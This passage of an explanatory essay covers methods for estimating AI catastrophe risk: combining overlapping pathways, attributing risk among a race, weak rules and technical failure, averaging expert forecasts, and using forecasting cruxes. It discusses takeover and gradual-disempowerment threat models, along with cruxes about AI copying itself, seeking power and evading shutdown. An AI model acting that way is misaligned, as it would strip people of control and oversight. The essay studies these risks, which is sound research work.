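In some pathways, people would struggle to identify any one failure as the cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses. These gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover.

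Suppose there is a 5% chance of a severe shock each year, and a resilient society has a 1% chance of collapsing permanently when one occurs. The yearly risk of permanent collapse is then 0.05%. If AI weakens society enough to raise that 1% to 20%, the yearly risk rises to 1%, which is 20 times as high. The shock could still be a drought or a financial crisis that AI didn't cause, so a forecaster who counts only catastrophes with AI as the immediate cause would miss this increase.

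Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's contrary view that an existential catastrophe is by nature "a single decisive event". The two views can be reconciled, because the final shock could be the decisive event even if most of its causes came earlier. But the difference matters for prevention, because guarding only against a sudden takeover would do little to stop the slow loss of resilience.

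Andrew Critch described a more economic version, called "the production web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), and Grey and Segerie include it among their scenarios. Companies automate more and more of their management because automated firms outcompete the rest. The firms trade mainly with one another, in ways too fast and complex for people to follow. They eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and clean water. This can happen without any single system rebelling, and a company that slowed down by itself would lose business to the others.

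Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to culture and politics in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people may lose much of their bargaining power even if they keep the right to vote. The losses could also reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence the state.

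A serious objection is that people would have many chances to notice and respond. If AI systems do what their users want, people could ask the systems for warnings and use them to defend their own interests. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace the systems. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if every realistic way of reversing it disappears.

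Defenders of the argument can reply that an AI system that serves its owner perfectly doesn't remove the competition between owners. Each company or country may see that people are losing influence and still fear falling behind if it alone keeps them in charge. This explains how people could lose much of their influence, but it doesn't show that the loss could never be reversed. An estimator should therefore give a separate probability to the loss being permanent.

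These slow pathways can also lead to fast ones. A misaligned system could more easily take over a society that had already given AI systems control of its factories and weapons. Such a catastrophe would have both accumulative and decisive causes, and competition would have contributed to it well before any technical failure.

The UK Government Office for Science describes five scenarios for 2030. In "Take-Off", AI progress accelerates, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety because they are racing each other. In "Augmented Growth", progress is steadier and international standards keep most systems secure. The office stresses that the real future will combine elements of several scenarios and could move from one to another.

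The original 2023 version of the exercise also shows how closely the factors depend on each other. Its analysts chose five uncertainties, including AI capability, safety and geopolitics, and gave each two extreme outcomes, producing 32 combinations. They tested the outcomes against one another, discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, and kept 13. Experts then voted for the five that were most varied and informative.

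The office gives no probabilities for its five scenarios. If someone assigned them probabilities that added up to 100%, none would be left for a future that began as "Augmented Growth" and turned into "Take-Off" when the international standards collapsed.

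## Adding pathways that overlap and dividing responsibility

Suppose an estimator has given three pathways probabilities of 10%, 15% and 20%. The total risk depends on these probabilities and on how often the pathways occur in the same futures.

### The highest and lowest possible totals

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. The first pathway occurs in 10 of them, the second in 15 and the third in 20.

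- If the pathways never coincide, 45 futures contain a catastrophe, so the total is 45%.
- If they are independent, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or 38.8%.
- If the two smaller pathways occur only in futures that also contain the largest, the total is 20%.

The total can't be more than 45%, because there are only 45 occurrences. It can't be less than 20%, because the largest pathway alone occurs in 20 futures. For any list of pathways, the total is at least the largest probability and at most the sum of all the probabilities, capped at 100%.

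A shared cause usually makes the total lower than it would be if the pathways were independent. Suppose all three pathways require an AI race, which has a 50% chance of happening. During a race, their probabilities are 20%, 30% and 40%, and they are otherwise independent. Each pathway still has its original overall probability, but the total is now 50% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), or 33.2%.

Shared causes raise the risk when a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail together, as in the beta-factor model. They lower the total risk across pathways, because any one pathway is enough to cause a catastrophe, and pathways that tend to coincide leave more futures without one. An estimator who assumes independence everywhere will therefore tend to underestimate the risk of each pathway and then overstate the total when combining them. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

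### When one catastrophe pre-empts another

If AI wipes out humanity in 2035, a war can't do so in 2040. The probability of a pathway can therefore mean either the chance that it would end in catastrophe if nothing else did so first, or the chance that it is the one that actually does. Events of the second kind never overlap, so the estimator can add their probabilities.

If the 10%, 15% and 20% are of the first kind, and the pathways are independent, each with a constant yearly risk, the total is still 38.8%. But the pathways have about an 8%, 13% and 18% chance, respectively, of being the one that happens.

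Eliminating the 20% pathway would reduce the total to 23.5%, a fall of about 15 percentage points. The fall is smaller than 18 points because in some of the futures where this pathway would have occurred, one of the others would occur anyway.

The benefit of reducing one risk therefore depends on the other risks. The philosopher Adam Elga, with Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, gives an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. The chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases it to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%. When they asked people to divide a fixed budget among several such risks, the participants spread the money too evenly.

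A commenter objected that real extinction risks are much lower, so adding up the reductions works well enough. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. The difference is also fairly small for the three pathways here, where taking one percentage point off the 20% pathway lowers the total by 0.77 points, compared with 0.68 for the 10% pathway.

### A survey of 272 experts

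How risks overlap is crucial for interpreting a large survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland, published in June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, and the experts could revise their answers after seeing other people's ratings and reasons. They estimated severity over the next five years only for risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

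A harm counted as catastrophic if it passed any of several thresholds, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and global democratic collapse. If organisations and governments added no new safeguards specific to AI, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

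Adding 18 risks of at least 10% each gives 180% or more, which is an expected number rather than a probability. It means that, on average, at least 1.8 of the risks would turn catastrophic. More than one can do so because the world can lose $100 billion in one disaster and then suffer another. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the others turned catastrophic only when the most likely one did, the chance would be 21.5%, the same as for that risk alone.

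The survey is therefore consistent with almost any total from 21.5% to 100%. Even the lower limit is approximate, because different experts rated different risks. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that "this joint probability was not assessed" and that the outcomes are probably correlated, so it would be wrong to quote the 85% as the experts' view.

The risks on the list probably overlap a lot. According to the main text, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, although the supplement describes the list as mutually exclusive by design. The list also mixes pathways with contributing causes. Competitive dynamics (16.6%) and governance failure (about 14%) appear as separate risks beside AI that pursues its own goals (about 17%).

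Some experts rated the contributing causes by the disasters they might lead to. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of a catastrophic outcome, calling it "a direct cause of other harms". Another revised their ratings for competitive dynamics because severe scenarios could result from companies cutting corners on safety.

Suppose a race leads a company to release a misaligned system, no regulator stops it, and the system shuts down power grids across several countries. This one disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The probabilities of those four risks add up to about 69%, but the risks could in principle all fall within the same 21.5% of futures.

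The survey's definition of a catastrophe is also much broader than the outcomes people usually mean by p(doom). One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing economy. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for much worse outcomes, such as 800 million deaths. They also note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

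Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although the fuller definition later in the article includes financial losses. The five risks it highlighted stood out for having the highest average severity, not for higher probabilities as reported. One of them, false information, had a 12.8% chance of a catastrophic outcome, lower than misalignment or governance failure.

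### Twelve labs and a 99.7% risk

Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* shows how much assuming independence can raise an estimate of total risk. The foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, compares pausing AI development with continuing it openly. In the pause scenario, development continues in 12 secret labs, and the calculator gives each a 38% chance of causing doom with a misaligned superintelligence. It treats these risks as independent, so the total is 1 − 0.62¹², or 99.7%.

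Its explanation is that secret labs don't share their discoveries, so every lab has to solve alignment by itself. But labs that work separately can still fail for the same reason. If 12 students sit an exam in separate rooms, they may all fail because the questions are too hard.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each lab has a 70% chance of failure if it is hard and a 6% chance if it is easy. Each lab's overall chance of failure is still 38%, but the chance that at least one fails is about 76%. If the labs always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 38%, however many labs there were.

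Pre-emption could also bring the total down to 38%. If the first superintelligence either destroys humanity or stops the other labs from building dangerous ones, only the first lab's risk counts toward the total. A safe system in a secret lab might not be able to stop 11 rivals, so the true figure could be higher.

The calculator already seems to include pre-emption of this kind in its open scenario, where 24 open labs and 6 secret ones each have an 8% chance of causing doom. Its total of 9.7% is the result if the 30 labs finish in random order, any failure is fatal, and the first open lab to succeed ends the danger by sharing its method. If the calculator combined the six secret labs' risks as it does in the pause scenario, those labs alone would produce a 39% risk. Part of the gap in its conclusion that "building beats pausing by 82 points" therefore comes from combining the labs' risks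 differently in the two scenarios.

### An invented example with three failures

Even when the total risk is clear, people may disagree about how much of it to attribute to each kind of failure. In this example, the numbers are invented and every catastrophe involves a technical failure. As in Greenblatt's table, the risk depends on political and competitive conditions.

An intense race has a 60% chance of happening. Effective rules have a 20% chance with a race and a 60% chance without one.

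| Conditions | Probability of the conditions | Risk under them | Contribution to the total | Share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, no effective rules | 48% | 40% | 19.2% | 72% |
| Race, effective rules | 12% | 20% | 2.4% | 9% |
| No race, no effective rules | 16% | 20% | 3.2% | 12% |
| No race, effective rules | 24% | 8% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | | 26.7% | 100% |

All three failures occur in 72% of catastrophes, and technical failure occurs alone in 7%. The shares for all the combinations add up to 100% because each catastrophe belongs to exactly one combination. Epidemiologists use a related method for diseases. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* divides cases among "causal pies", which are sets of causes that together produce a disease, so the shares add up to 100%.

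However, a failure can be present without affecting the outcome. The risk is 40% in a race without effective rules, but it would have been 8% with effective rules and no race. If better conditions never cause a catastrophe that worse ones would have avoided, a fifth of the catastrophes in the first row would have happened anyway.

### Why the shares add up to 195%

To find out how much difference each failure makes, the estimator can remove one at a time and recalculate the total:

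- Without a race, effective rules have a 60% chance, so the total is 60% × 8% + 40% × 20%, or 12.8%. This is 52% lower than before.
- If rules are always effective, the total is 60% × 20% + 40% × 8%, or 15.2%. This is 43% lower.
- If people solve technical safety, the total is zero, which is 100% lower.

The three reductions add up to 195% because they overlap. Removing any one failure prevents a catastrophe that needs all three, so that catastrophe counts in full towards each reduction. For the same reason, removing both the race and the weakness in the rules cuts the risk by 70%, less than the 95% total of their separate reductions.

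The 100% for technical failure follows from how the example defines a catastrophe. It doesn't show that technical research is the best investment, or that solving technical safety would prevent a war or stop people from misusing AI.

Epidemiologists find the same pattern in diseases with several causes. They use the population attributable fraction, which is the share of cases that would not occur if a risk factor were absent. In *Sex-specific risk factors for new-onset heart failure*, the fractions for one type of heart failure in women were 39% for high blood pressure, 28% for high cholesterol and 19% for smoking, with smaller fractions for four other factors. These seven fractions add up to 117%, but the combined fraction for all eight factors in the study was 71%.

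*Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains that some heart disease may result from smoking, inactivity and a poor diet together. Such cases count towards all three causes. This overlap can give doctors several ways to prevent the same case.

A 52% share for the race therefore doesn't mean that other causes account for only 48%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar interpretation of breast cancer figures. The major known risk factors had an attributable fraction of about 25%, and some people took this to mean that the causes of the other 75% of cases were unknown.

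The 52% also includes an indirect benefit, because ending the race makes effective rules more likely. If ending the race did not change the chance of effective rules, the cut would be 41%. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, make the same point about strokes. A better diet can prevent some strokes directly and others by lowering blood pressure, but many calculations leave out this second effect.

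Their method needs a diagram of which factors affect which, and the diagram can't contain loops. This is a problem for AI because a race can weaken rules, and weak rules can intensify the race. The invented example includes only the first effect, so the 43% for rules may be too low. An analyst could model both effects by dividing the future into stages, with the rules in one stage affecting the race in the next, but this would require many more probabilities.

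### Forcing the shares to add up to 100%

Another approach is to remove the failures one after another and credit each with the resulting reduction in risk. The shares then always add up to 100%, but they depend on the order of removal.

| Order of removal | Race | Weak rules | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, rules, technical | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Race, technical, rules | 52% | 0% | 48% |
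| Rules, race, technical | 27% | 43% | 30% |
| Rules, technical, race | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| Technical, race, rules | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Technical, rules, race | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 22% | 17% | 61% |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1951 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. It is the only method that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For example, two causes that make the same difference in every situation get equal shares, and a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing.

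Ferguson and colleagues use the same averaging for ten risk factors for stroke. Ten factors have about 3.6 million possible orders, so they recommend averaging over a random sample of at least 1,000 orders.

Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, propose using a single order, the one in which the causes act. If the race comes first, then the rules, then the technical failure, their shares are 52%, 18% and 30%. Shapley values, calculated from the same facts, give technical failure 61% instead of 30%.

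Readers can easily mistake a Shapley value for the benefit of fixing a problem. The race has a share of 22%, but ending it would cut the risk by 52%. The shares also depend on how finely the estimator divides the causes. Technical failure requires an AI system to misbehave and its developers' safeguards to fail to stop it. If the estimator lists these as separate failures, and fixing either one would prevent the catastrophe, their combined share rises to 72% and the race's share falls to 15%, even though the race hasn't changed.

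Shapley values also don't determine who is morally responsible. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about responsibility separately, defining it as a mix of obligation, ability to address the risk and causal influence. On a five-point scale, the experts generally gave 4 or 5 both to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They generally gave 2 or 3 to members of the public affected by AI.

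These ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a developer's high score doesn't reduce a regulator's. This seems better than giving regulators 17% of the blame, because a regulator can have a strong duty to prevent a danger it did little to create. But Saeri and colleagues warn that when many people share responsibility, nobody may act on it. They also point out that competitive pressure can weaken developers' precautions and lead them to lobby for weaker regulation, so developers and regulators, the two groups with the most responsibility, may fail together.

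### Choosing which share to use

Someone who says that a race causes "half the risk" may be answering any of several questions.

| Question | Race | Weak rules | Technical failure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often is this failure present in a catastrophe? | 81% | 84% | 100% | 265% |
| How much would the risk fall if this failure alone disappeared? | 52% | 43% | 100% | 195% |
| How much credit does it get if we average over every order of removal? | 22% | 17% | 61% | 100% |

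The first row is useful for deciding what to watch for, and the third for dividing a total in a report or budget. The second is closest to what a funder or government needs, but nobody can completely eliminate a race or a technical problem, so it helps to calculate the effect of a realistic change.

In this example, lowering the chance of a race from 60% to 50% reduces the total risk by 2.3 percentage points. Raising the chance of effective rules during a race from 20% to 30% reduces it by 1.2 points. A technical advance that cut the risk by a tenth under all four conditions would reduce it by 2.7 points. If the three cost about the same, the technical advance would be the best choice. If it cost twice as much as lowering the chance of a race, lowering that chance would reduce the risk more for the same money.

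## Measuring uncertainty and testing the estimate

Suppose two experts judge the same three-step pathway, and one gives every step a 90% chance while the other gives every step 10%. Multiplying each expert's numbers gives 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. But averaging the two experts at each step first gives 50% three times, and multiplying those averages gives 12.5%.

The first calculation assumes that one expert's overall view is roughly right and the other's is wrong. The second assumes that each step is a separate question, so the pessimist could easily be right about one step and wrong about the next. Anyone who publishes "50%, 50%, 50%" is making the second assumption, perhaps without noticing, and readers can't tell that neither expert gave 50% for any step.

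### How 18.7% became 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. One entry, an essay by a health economist, argued that people who worry about AI overestimate the risk because they ignore how widely opinions vary about each step.

The evidence came from a survey of 42 people on internet forums where AI risk is a common topic. They estimated the probability of each step in a chain adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI. A computer then picked one person's answer at random, separately for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations.

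The survey's risk estimate was 18.7% with a single figure for each step. The 5,000 mixed forecasts averaged 9.6%, but about half were below 3% and about 5% were at 50% or more. They are lopsided because one low answer greatly reduces the product and no high answer can raise it again. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change the result.

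The economist's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low forecasts much more influence than the ordinary mean does. The fall to 1.6% therefore came from both mixing different people's answers and using this average. After a reader asked about this, the economist also calculated the results with each person's answers kept together.

| | Each person's answers kept together | Answers mixed across people |
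|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Most of the fall comes from the type of average.

The main objection to mixing is that it treats a person's answers to different steps as unrelated. Someone who is optimistic about aligning AI may well be optimistic about containing it too, and if we learn they were wrong about the first, we should trust them less on the second. The economist agreed that this was the essay's biggest weakness, but found only modest correlations between the survey answers. That seems a fair defence of this particular survey, though mixing still cut the mean by almost half. For the two experts at the start of this section, mixing would cut the mean from 36.5% to 12.5%.

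The simulation shows that about half of the possible combinations of the respondents' opinions multiply to less than 3%. It doesn't show the economist's other conclusion, that we probably live in a low-risk world. If the survey had instead covered a chain of steps needed for survival, the same method would have produced many forecasts in which survival was very unlikely.

Suppose the risk is either 1% or 29%, depending on some fact about how AI works, and each is equally likely. The average is 15%, but a policy designed for a 15% risk may be too strict if the real risk is 1% and too weak if it is 29%. Finding out which is true could be worth a lot of money.

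### Mean, median or geometric mean

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product, which here is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%, whereas the ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. The choice of mean can matter much more with more forecasts. This table uses five invented forecasts.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
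|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 15.2% | 5% | 3.7% |
| Same, but the lowest is 0.0001% | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Same as the first row, but the highest is 95% | 22.2% | 5% | 6.1% |

When most forecasts are low, the mean depends mainly on the highest ones. The geometric mean is sensitive to extreme forecasts at both ends, and the median is not.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the ordinary mean to combine experts' probabilities. If one expert is right and we have no idea which, the mean is the right answer. It also ensures that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%.

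Readers replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth, who is confused, puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. They also cited 856 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, on which the geometric mean of the odds had an average squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. That advantage is real but small, and no question about human extinction will ever be resolved to test whether it holds there.

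I think the arithmetic mean is better for making decisions when the forecasts represent rival models, but not when some of them are obvious mistakes. One reader of the economist's essay gave the example of a bet whose chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. The bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The true chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and someone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

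No average of experts' estimates works if the experts have seen different evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two experts each find independent evidence that lowers their own estimate to 25%. Someone who has both pieces of evidence should estimate 10%, but any average of the two experts' estimates would be 25%.

### Separating ignorance from chance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a six-sided die with three sides you have seen and three you haven't. Of the sides you have seen, one has a star and two are blank. The die therefore has between one and four stars, so the chance of rolling one is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. You might estimate it at 1 in 3, the share of stars on the sides you have seen, but that single number leaves out the range.

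A single probability doesn't show the difference between these numbers. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, with the remainder counted as ignorance. For the die, the evidence for a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and ignorance is 3/6. Dividing the evidence for a star by the total evidence gives the original probability of 1/3.

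The same evidence for a catastrophe can be compatible with very different probabilities of one. Lohn uses the starting estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, in which the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and the median worried participant put it at 25%.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
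| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

These shares are invented, and Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that they also disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe. But the questions would be useful even if nobody calculated anything from the answers, because a person whose 25% estimate rests on almost no evidence should change it quickly when they get more.

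The mathematics is harder to trust because the result depends on how each expert's remaining uncertainty is treated. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined certainty is 32% if the rest of each answer is ignorance, but one standard rule gives 4.2% if the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

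### Allowing for a wrong model

All of these methods assume that the breakdown has the right steps. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the result is really the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

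P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A).

Suppose an estimator works through a chain of steps and gets a risk of 0.1%. The estimator is 90% sure the chain is sound, and would put the risk at 5% if it isn't. The total is 90% × 0.1% + 10% × 5%, or 0.59%. That is almost six times the original figure, and about 85% of it comes from the possibility that the chain is wrong. More research that cut the chain's result to 0.01% would lower the total only to 0.51%.

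The correction matters most for very low estimates. If the chain gave 80% instead, the same assumptions would lower the total to 72.5%, a much smaller proportional change. Ord and colleagues applied their argument to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth, and concluded that the risk was larger than the official estimates, though not necessarily large.

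The 5% is the weak point. By definition, it can't come from the model that has failed, so the estimator needs a direct judgement or a second model. If a critic put it at 0.001% instead, the total would be about 0.09%, and the formula can't show which figure is right.

Analysts can sometimes test one assumption at a time. One forum essay on AI risk took a model that fixed the order of events and let alignment and catastrophe happen in either order, which reduced the estimated risk by about a third. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) criticizes the structure of Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories, arguing that for someone with no evidence either way, the relationships between the layers of protection make the risk higher than it first appears.

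### What happened to earlier estimates

The 1975 US Reactor Safety Study is the obvious precedent for breaking a risk estimate into parts this way. It estimated that a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it couldn't tell whether this estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. The group blamed sparse data and weak statistics, among other things. It also thought fault trees and event trees were sound methods and that the NRC should use them more.

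In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. US commercial reactors had by then accumulated only several hundred reactor-years of operation, and at the study's rate, the chance of a melt in 500 reactor-years is about 2.5%. One accident isn't enough to show that the rate was wrong. The accident gave more support to the study's account of causes, which had identified small leaks and operator error as important, since both contributed to the melt.

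The reactor analysts had records of how often pumps and valves fail, and still claimed to know more than they did. This should worry anyone who puts a narrow range around an estimate of AI risk. The reactor study was still useful for finding weaknesses, even though its total risk estimate was doubtful.

AI forecasts have only a short track record. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts predicted, among other things, how well AI would do on several standard tests. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, while the experts' median was 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

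These results bear on the early steps in a risk estimate, such as when powerful AI will exist. They are a good reason to distrust slow timelines, including those behind some very low estimates of risk by 2050. They are much less informative about whether safeguards will fail, and a forecaster who is wrong about the speed of AI progress can still be right about the danger.

### What would change the minds of sceptics and worriers

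The same difficulty came up in the Forecasting Research Institute's project with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. Its organisers asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Yet the sceptics' median estimate only moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after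 the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worrier, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this result, even though it sounds like a failure. Suppose a worrier at 20% would go to 30% if the answer to a question is yes and 10% if it is no, while a sceptic at 1% would go to 1.5% or 0.5%. Both think yes and no are equally likely. The gap between them would be 28.5 points after a yes and 9.5 after a no, which averages 19 points, the same as now. If the worrier would stay the more worried of the two whatever the answer, a question can narrow their gap on average only if they disagree about how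 likely each answer is.

The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Sceptics generally gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and said demonstrations would change their views. Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

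In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that people worried about AI risk rely on long arguments because they are predicting a break with history and have to explain why it would happen. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that a complicated argument probably isn't a good one if it fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it is weaker because the 2022 tournament showed that good general forecasters can do badly on AI.

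In *Conditional Trees*, a second project by the same institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions more systematically. They asked 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters which nearer-term events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that risk.

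The score for each question is the information it would provide, as a percentage of what the forecaster would gain from learning the final answer. An event scores well only if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the estimate a lot.

| Event | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems restrict many people's basic freedoms in some country by 2030, for instance by freezing assets or blocking votes | 3.55% |
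| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050, at a cost of more than $5 million | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites (success at aligning superintelligence) | 0.28% |

The top event combines a technical failure or misuse with a governance failure. Deaths might lead to better rules, but a weak response to them would suggest that the next disaster could go uncorrected too.

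Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A popular question about when machines will match human intelligence scored only 0.14%. Progress in many AI capabilities was also a poor crux in the earlier project. So AI's unexpectedly fast progress may have changed these forecasters' views less than an outsider would expect, although the revenue question suggests that some commercial news should matter to them.

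Eight people are too few to settle which events matter most. The experts in the study were all very worried and the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two groups' preferences differed because of their jobs, their forecasting skill or their views on AI.

### Testing an estimate

Suppose an estimator gives a 61% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system, a 50% chance that safeguards then fail, and a 22% chance that people then fail to regain control. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 6.7%.

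The easiest test is to compare the product with a direct estimate, ideally one written down before doing the multiplication. If the direct estimate is higher, say 15%, then either it is too high, the probability given to some step is too low, or the estimator has other pathways in mind. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions had a gap of this kind. It is better to find out which explanation is right than to average the two figures, which would hide the problem.

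The next test is to divide the problem in another way. Here the estimator tries weighting by whether there is an AI race:

| | Chance | Dangerous system | Safeguards fail | Control lost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70% | 70% | 60% | 30% | 12.6% |
| No race | 30% | 40% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |

The weighted total is 9.0%, about a third higher than before. The original chain used 22% for the last step, which is roughly the average over all futures. But if a dangerous system exists and the safeguards have failed, there is a 91% chance that the world is in a race, where control is harder to regain. The last step should therefore be 28%, and the middle step 53%. With those changes, the chain also gives 9.0%.

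Then the estimator varies each input between a low and a high value that they could honestly defend, keeping the others fixed.

| Step | Low and high values | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system | 50% to 80% | 7.4% to 11.9% |
| Safeguards fail | 30% to 75% | 5.1% to 12.8% |
| Control lost | 5% to 70% | 1.6% to 22.6% |

The last step deserves most of the estimator's attention. But this test changes only one input at a time, and the errors may all go in the same direction, as they may in the bow-tie estimate of 12.8%. The total ranges from 0.75% with all three inputs low to 42% with all three high.

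Finally, the estimator names an event that would change the estimate, and by how much. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that by 2030 an independent evaluator will catch a model evading shutdown outside a test, and they would raise their estimate from 9% to 25% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, their estimate must fall to 5%. Staying at 9% would be a mistake, because the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one (20% × 25% + 80% × 5% = 9%).

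This check catches a common habit of counting warnings as evidence but ignoring years without them. In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' illustrations, a worried participant with an estimate of 25% would lower it to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance occurred, and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two figures average 25%, as the check requires.

Planning for several observations at once is harder. A model that can evade shutdown is probably also good at writing and running its own software, so seeing both should move an estimate by less than the sum of their separate effects. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this as an unsolved problem in its project because it didn't ask participants how the events were related.

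### What risk modellers say is missing

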